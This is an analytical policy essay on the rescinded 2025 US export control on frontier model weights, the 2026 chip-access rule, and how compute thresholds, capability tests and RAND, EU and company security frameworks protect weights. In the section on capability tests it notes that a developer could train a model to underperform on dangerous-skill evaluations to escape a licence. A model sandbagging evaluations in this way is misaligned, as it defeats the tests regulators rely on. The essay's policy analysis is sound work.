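The rule created a new category of controlled technology, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained on at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. For most of the world, the detailed provisions set a presumption of denial, which means that BIS would normally refuse. They set a presumption of approval for 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The rule's overview is stricter and describes a presumption of denial for every application.

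Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country often did not need a licence. They could keep weights in almost any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the recipient took specified security measures. They could also let their foreign employees work with the weights, although US law normally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The rule also covered developers outside the United States if they had trained their models on chips made with US technology.

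The Bureau of Industry and Security placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so foreign customers could keep using the best models while the weights stayed in guarded places. This also left distillation unrestricted, since it requires only a model's answers.

Because thieves don't apply for export licences, the rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of copies abroad and requiring better protection for them. BIS argued that exporting advanced models anywhere, even to a trustworthy ally, increases the risk that someone will steal or divert them.

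BIS did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have achieved nothing. Government experts also agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten national security. The threshold therefore marked the limit of what was widely available in January 2025, and nobody could expect that limit to stay the same.

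### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

The rule did not cover published weights. At the time, no open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best ones were less capable than the best closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the difference in capability partly to less training compute and partly to methods that closed developers kept secret. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups use them to study AI safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation programs.

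BIS also set an allowance for companies that download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. They could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The allowance made no difference to the open models of the time. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so even with the full allowance it would have stayed far below the 10^26 threshold. The allowance would have begun to matter for an open model trained on about 8 × 10^25 operations, where the two limits are also equal.

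Another exemption was based directly on the cost gap. BIS did not require a licence for a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert it when a better one was free. The threshold for requiring a licence would rise whenever a developer released an open-weight model more powerful than the previous best.

The legal wording didn't quite achieve this. It exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it takes to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would become exempt, as BIS intended. But if an efficient developer then published an equally capable model that took only 5 × 10^25 operations, the exemption, read literally, would cover only closed models below 5 × 10^25, which were never controlled. A company that had spent 2 × 10^26 operations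 on a worse model would still need a licence, although thieves would have little reason to steal its weights. BIS could perhaps have avoided this through its guidance, since exporters could classify their own models with the help of technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

### Rescission and the law today

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Companies and allied governments had also protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

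A year after the announcement, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department had not yet taken the steps needed to rescind it. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the department had meanwhile drafted and withdrawn one possible replacement for AI chip exports.

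The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the US export control on model weights in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's summary, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), confirms that the rule removed category 4E091, the extension to weights trained abroad, and the licence exception for partner countries. Morrison Foerster notes that some provisions on chips survive.

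The new rule focuses on chips, including those that a company uses remotely. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

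The objections of May 2025 concerned the burden on American companies, not whether weights are valuable or easy to copy, so the repeal is poor evidence against the argument for guarding weights. The repeal leaves US export policy relying on chip controls to keep rivals from getting advanced models. Those controls may be the more durable half of the original design. Khawam's Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

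### A fixed threshold when methods improve

The Bureau of Industry and Security used training compute as a stand-in for performance, citing a general consensus that more compute gives better results for a given architecture. But architectures and other methods change. If they become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations will need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold.

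The number of chips falls with it. Suppose an H100 performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, slightly fewer than DeepSeek got from each chip when it trained V3. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 93 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $185 million. This is close to the $200 million in the running example.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
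|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 39,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,300 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 150 |

After two years at the cautious rate, a rival would still need thousands of advanced chips, as BIS claims, but at the fastest rate it would need so few that export controls would have trouble stopping it from getting them.

Capabilities that start above the compute threshold drop below it as training methods improve. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 drops below it after about 18 months if methods become three times as efficient each year, and after seven months if they become sixteen times as efficient.

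OpenAI's 2025 releases show how counting training operations can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 came out weeks after the rule. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates, and assuming the same speed per chip, its final run took about 2 × 10^26 operations, but the full range extends from just under the rule's threshold of 10^26 to about four times that threshold. GPT-5 was the better model and took less compute. If GPT-5's training stayed under the threshold and GPT-4.5's did not, OpenAI would have needed a licence to export the weights of only the weaker model.

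Such a gap in coverage matters if one company has kept the better methods secret. Its model may have no equal anywhere, which makes the weights attractive to a thief, yet the threshold exempts them because the company trained the model so efficiently. The gap matters less when the methods are public, because other developers will soon offer models as good as the exempt one, and by BIS's own reasoning a control on it would then be ineffective.

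The chip limit in the 2026 rule will become less effective in the same way. At the speed assumed above, about 760 H100s can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. If training methods become three times as efficient each year for two more years, the same chips could achieve in a year what would take more than 6 × 10^25 operations with today's methods. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then have to supervise many more data centres.

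### Fixed lines, moving lines and tests of capability

A regulator who wants to update a compute threshold first has to decide whether it should mark a fixed level of danger or follow the moving frontier. The two aims, which Toner distinguishes, require opposite changes.

To keep covering every model with a particular dangerous skill, the regulator has to lower the threshold as methods improve, from 10^26 operations to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years at the cautious rate. The rule then applies to more developers each year, most of whom have built nothing dangerous. To cover only the newest and largest models, the regulator has to raise the threshold. If each year spending on the largest runs grows 2.4-fold and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, those runs grow about 3.4-fold a year, and the threshold would have to reach about 1.1 × 10^27 after two years. That is a hundred times higher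 than the lowered threshold. If the threshold stays at 10^26, the rule gradually misses more models with the dangerous skill and covers more models that are not among the largest.

The alternative is a capability test, which might check whether a model has a specified dangerous skill and whether a model with the same skill is already free to download. The table applies each approach to four invented models, two years after a regulator first sets the threshold at 10^26.

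| Closed model | Line fixed at 10^26 | Line raised to 1.1 × 10^27 | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model, 2 × 10^27 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered if testers find the dangerous skill |
| Model built with secret efficient methods, 5 × 10^25 operations, dangerous and without an open equal | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Inefficient model, 2 × 10^26 operations, worse than the best open model | Covered needlessly | Exempt | Exempt |
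| Small specialised biology model, 10^23 operations, dangerous in that one field | Missed | Missed | Covered if somebody tests for that skill |

In theory, the capability test holds up best, but it relies on good tests and honest results. Developers competing for customers want high scores, but one who wants to avoid a licence could train a model to do badly on the relevant questions. Testers may also miss a skill that users draw out later with better software or further training.

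Timing is another difficulty, because protection has to be in place when training ends, before testing is finished. A compute threshold is much easier to apply in time. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that developers set a compute budget at the outset, so they know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

It therefore makes sense to combine compute thresholds with capability tests. A fairly low compute threshold can determine which developers must secure their weights during training and test the finished model, and the test results can determine how much protection the model needs afterwards. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds. BIS also regarded compute as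 a provisional measure and promised to consider better measures of capability when they became available.

### Why current standards protect weights

Developers still have technical standards, European rules and their own policies to guide them, but none of these sets the level of protection a model needs by what it cost to train.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures, for reaching the third of RAND's five security levels. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible and are meant to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a developer could phase them in within six to 12 months.

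Reaching SL3 takes longer than the four to seven months by which open models have recently trailed closed ones on several tests. A developer who started work on SL3 after finishing a model might not finish until an equally capable model was free to download. The controls make more sense as protection for a series of models, including those the developer has not trained yet.

RAND's later work on training methods adds a second scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its algorithmic insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. They leave the choice of level to the company, which has to judge what its assets are worth. As retraining gets cheaper, a developer whose rivals have plenty of chips may want to shift some effort from protecting weights to protecting insights. It can't separate the two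 completely, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. For the same reason, a model's weights may still reveal secret methods after someone has published an equally capable model.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires protection against systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Developers must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

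Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind likewise tie security to what a model can do. Their frameworks from the first half of 2025 set capability thresholds, such as meaningful help with making biological weapons, and require or recommend stronger security for models that reach them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Google DeepMind also cites the removal of safeguards as a reason for security, and it recommends higher RAND security levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research than for models that could assist with cyberattacks.

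If training gets cheaper, these reasons will hold up better than an argument based on cost. But the rules differ in what they require once an attacker can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### When an equal model is free to download

The European code has the most explicit rule, which exempts a model from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise the developer has to protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them.

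The code's exemption resembles the one in the US rule of 2025, but it compares capabilities directly, which avoids the problems of counting operations. It covers only models that are inferior to the best open model, so one that only matches it must still be guarded. A harder case is a model that is worse than an open one on average but better at finding software flaws. If developers could rely on average scores, they could stop guarding this model even though it has a skill that a thief wants. The exemption is much safer if the open model has to be better at every dangerous skill.

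RAND's security levels have no expiry date, because they describe what it takes to stop a given class of attacker. They don't cover when to stop protecting a model. However, RAND's 2024 report did make the level of protection depend partly on what is available elsewhere. A regulator that ordered developers to meet SL3 would drop that condition unless the order included it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its own requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with a comparable capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An open-weight release could count as a system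 without comparable safeguards, since its developer can't control what people do with the copies.

### When other developers have weaker security

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed the same capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation. If it did lower its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

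Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommends its security levels for the whole industry. The company said its decision to adopt them might depend on whether other developers did too.

All three companies thus recognise that an attacker can go to a less secure developer. But a careful developer that relaxes its security can still add to the risk. In the earlier example of three companies with equal models, one company cut its own yearly risk of theft from 20% to 2%, which lowered the attacker's overall chance of success from 49% to 37%. If that company dropped its extra protection because its rivals had none, the overall chance would return to 49%. The argument for relaxing is stronger when the other companies are almost defenceless. If the attacker had an 80% chance against each of the other two, the same decision would raise the overall chance only from 96.1% to 96.8%.

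Weak security at another company may also spread a model less widely than an open release, which lets everyone with suitable hardware use it. A state that steals the weights may keep them to itself, leaving criminal groups without access. If a careful developer then relaxed its own security, it could give those groups their first opportunity to steal a model like it.

| Instrument | What brings a model under protection | If an open model is at least as good | If other developers are less secure |
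|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of 2025 | At least 10^26 training operations | Exempt if less powerful than the best open model | Extends to foreign developers who use chips made with US technology |
| RAND's SL3 | The developer's choice, according to the attackers it wants to stop | No expiry within the level itself | Does not affect what the level requires |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk under the AI Act | Exempt if inferior to a downloadable model | Applies the same commitments to every signatory |
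| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dangerous capability | May relax, under conditions | May relax, but must stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dangerous capability | May relax if the open developer lacks equivalent safeguards | May relax, while acknowledging the risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Dangerous capability | Depends partly on what the rest of the industry does | Adoption may depend on other developers |

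Exempting a model because equal or better open models exist also exposes it to thieves who want an exact copy so they can attack the original. A bank that uses a two-year-old closed model to handle customers' requests could be harmed if the model's weights were stolen, even if far better models were free to download. Starting the exemption only after the developer has withdrawn the model from service would address this.
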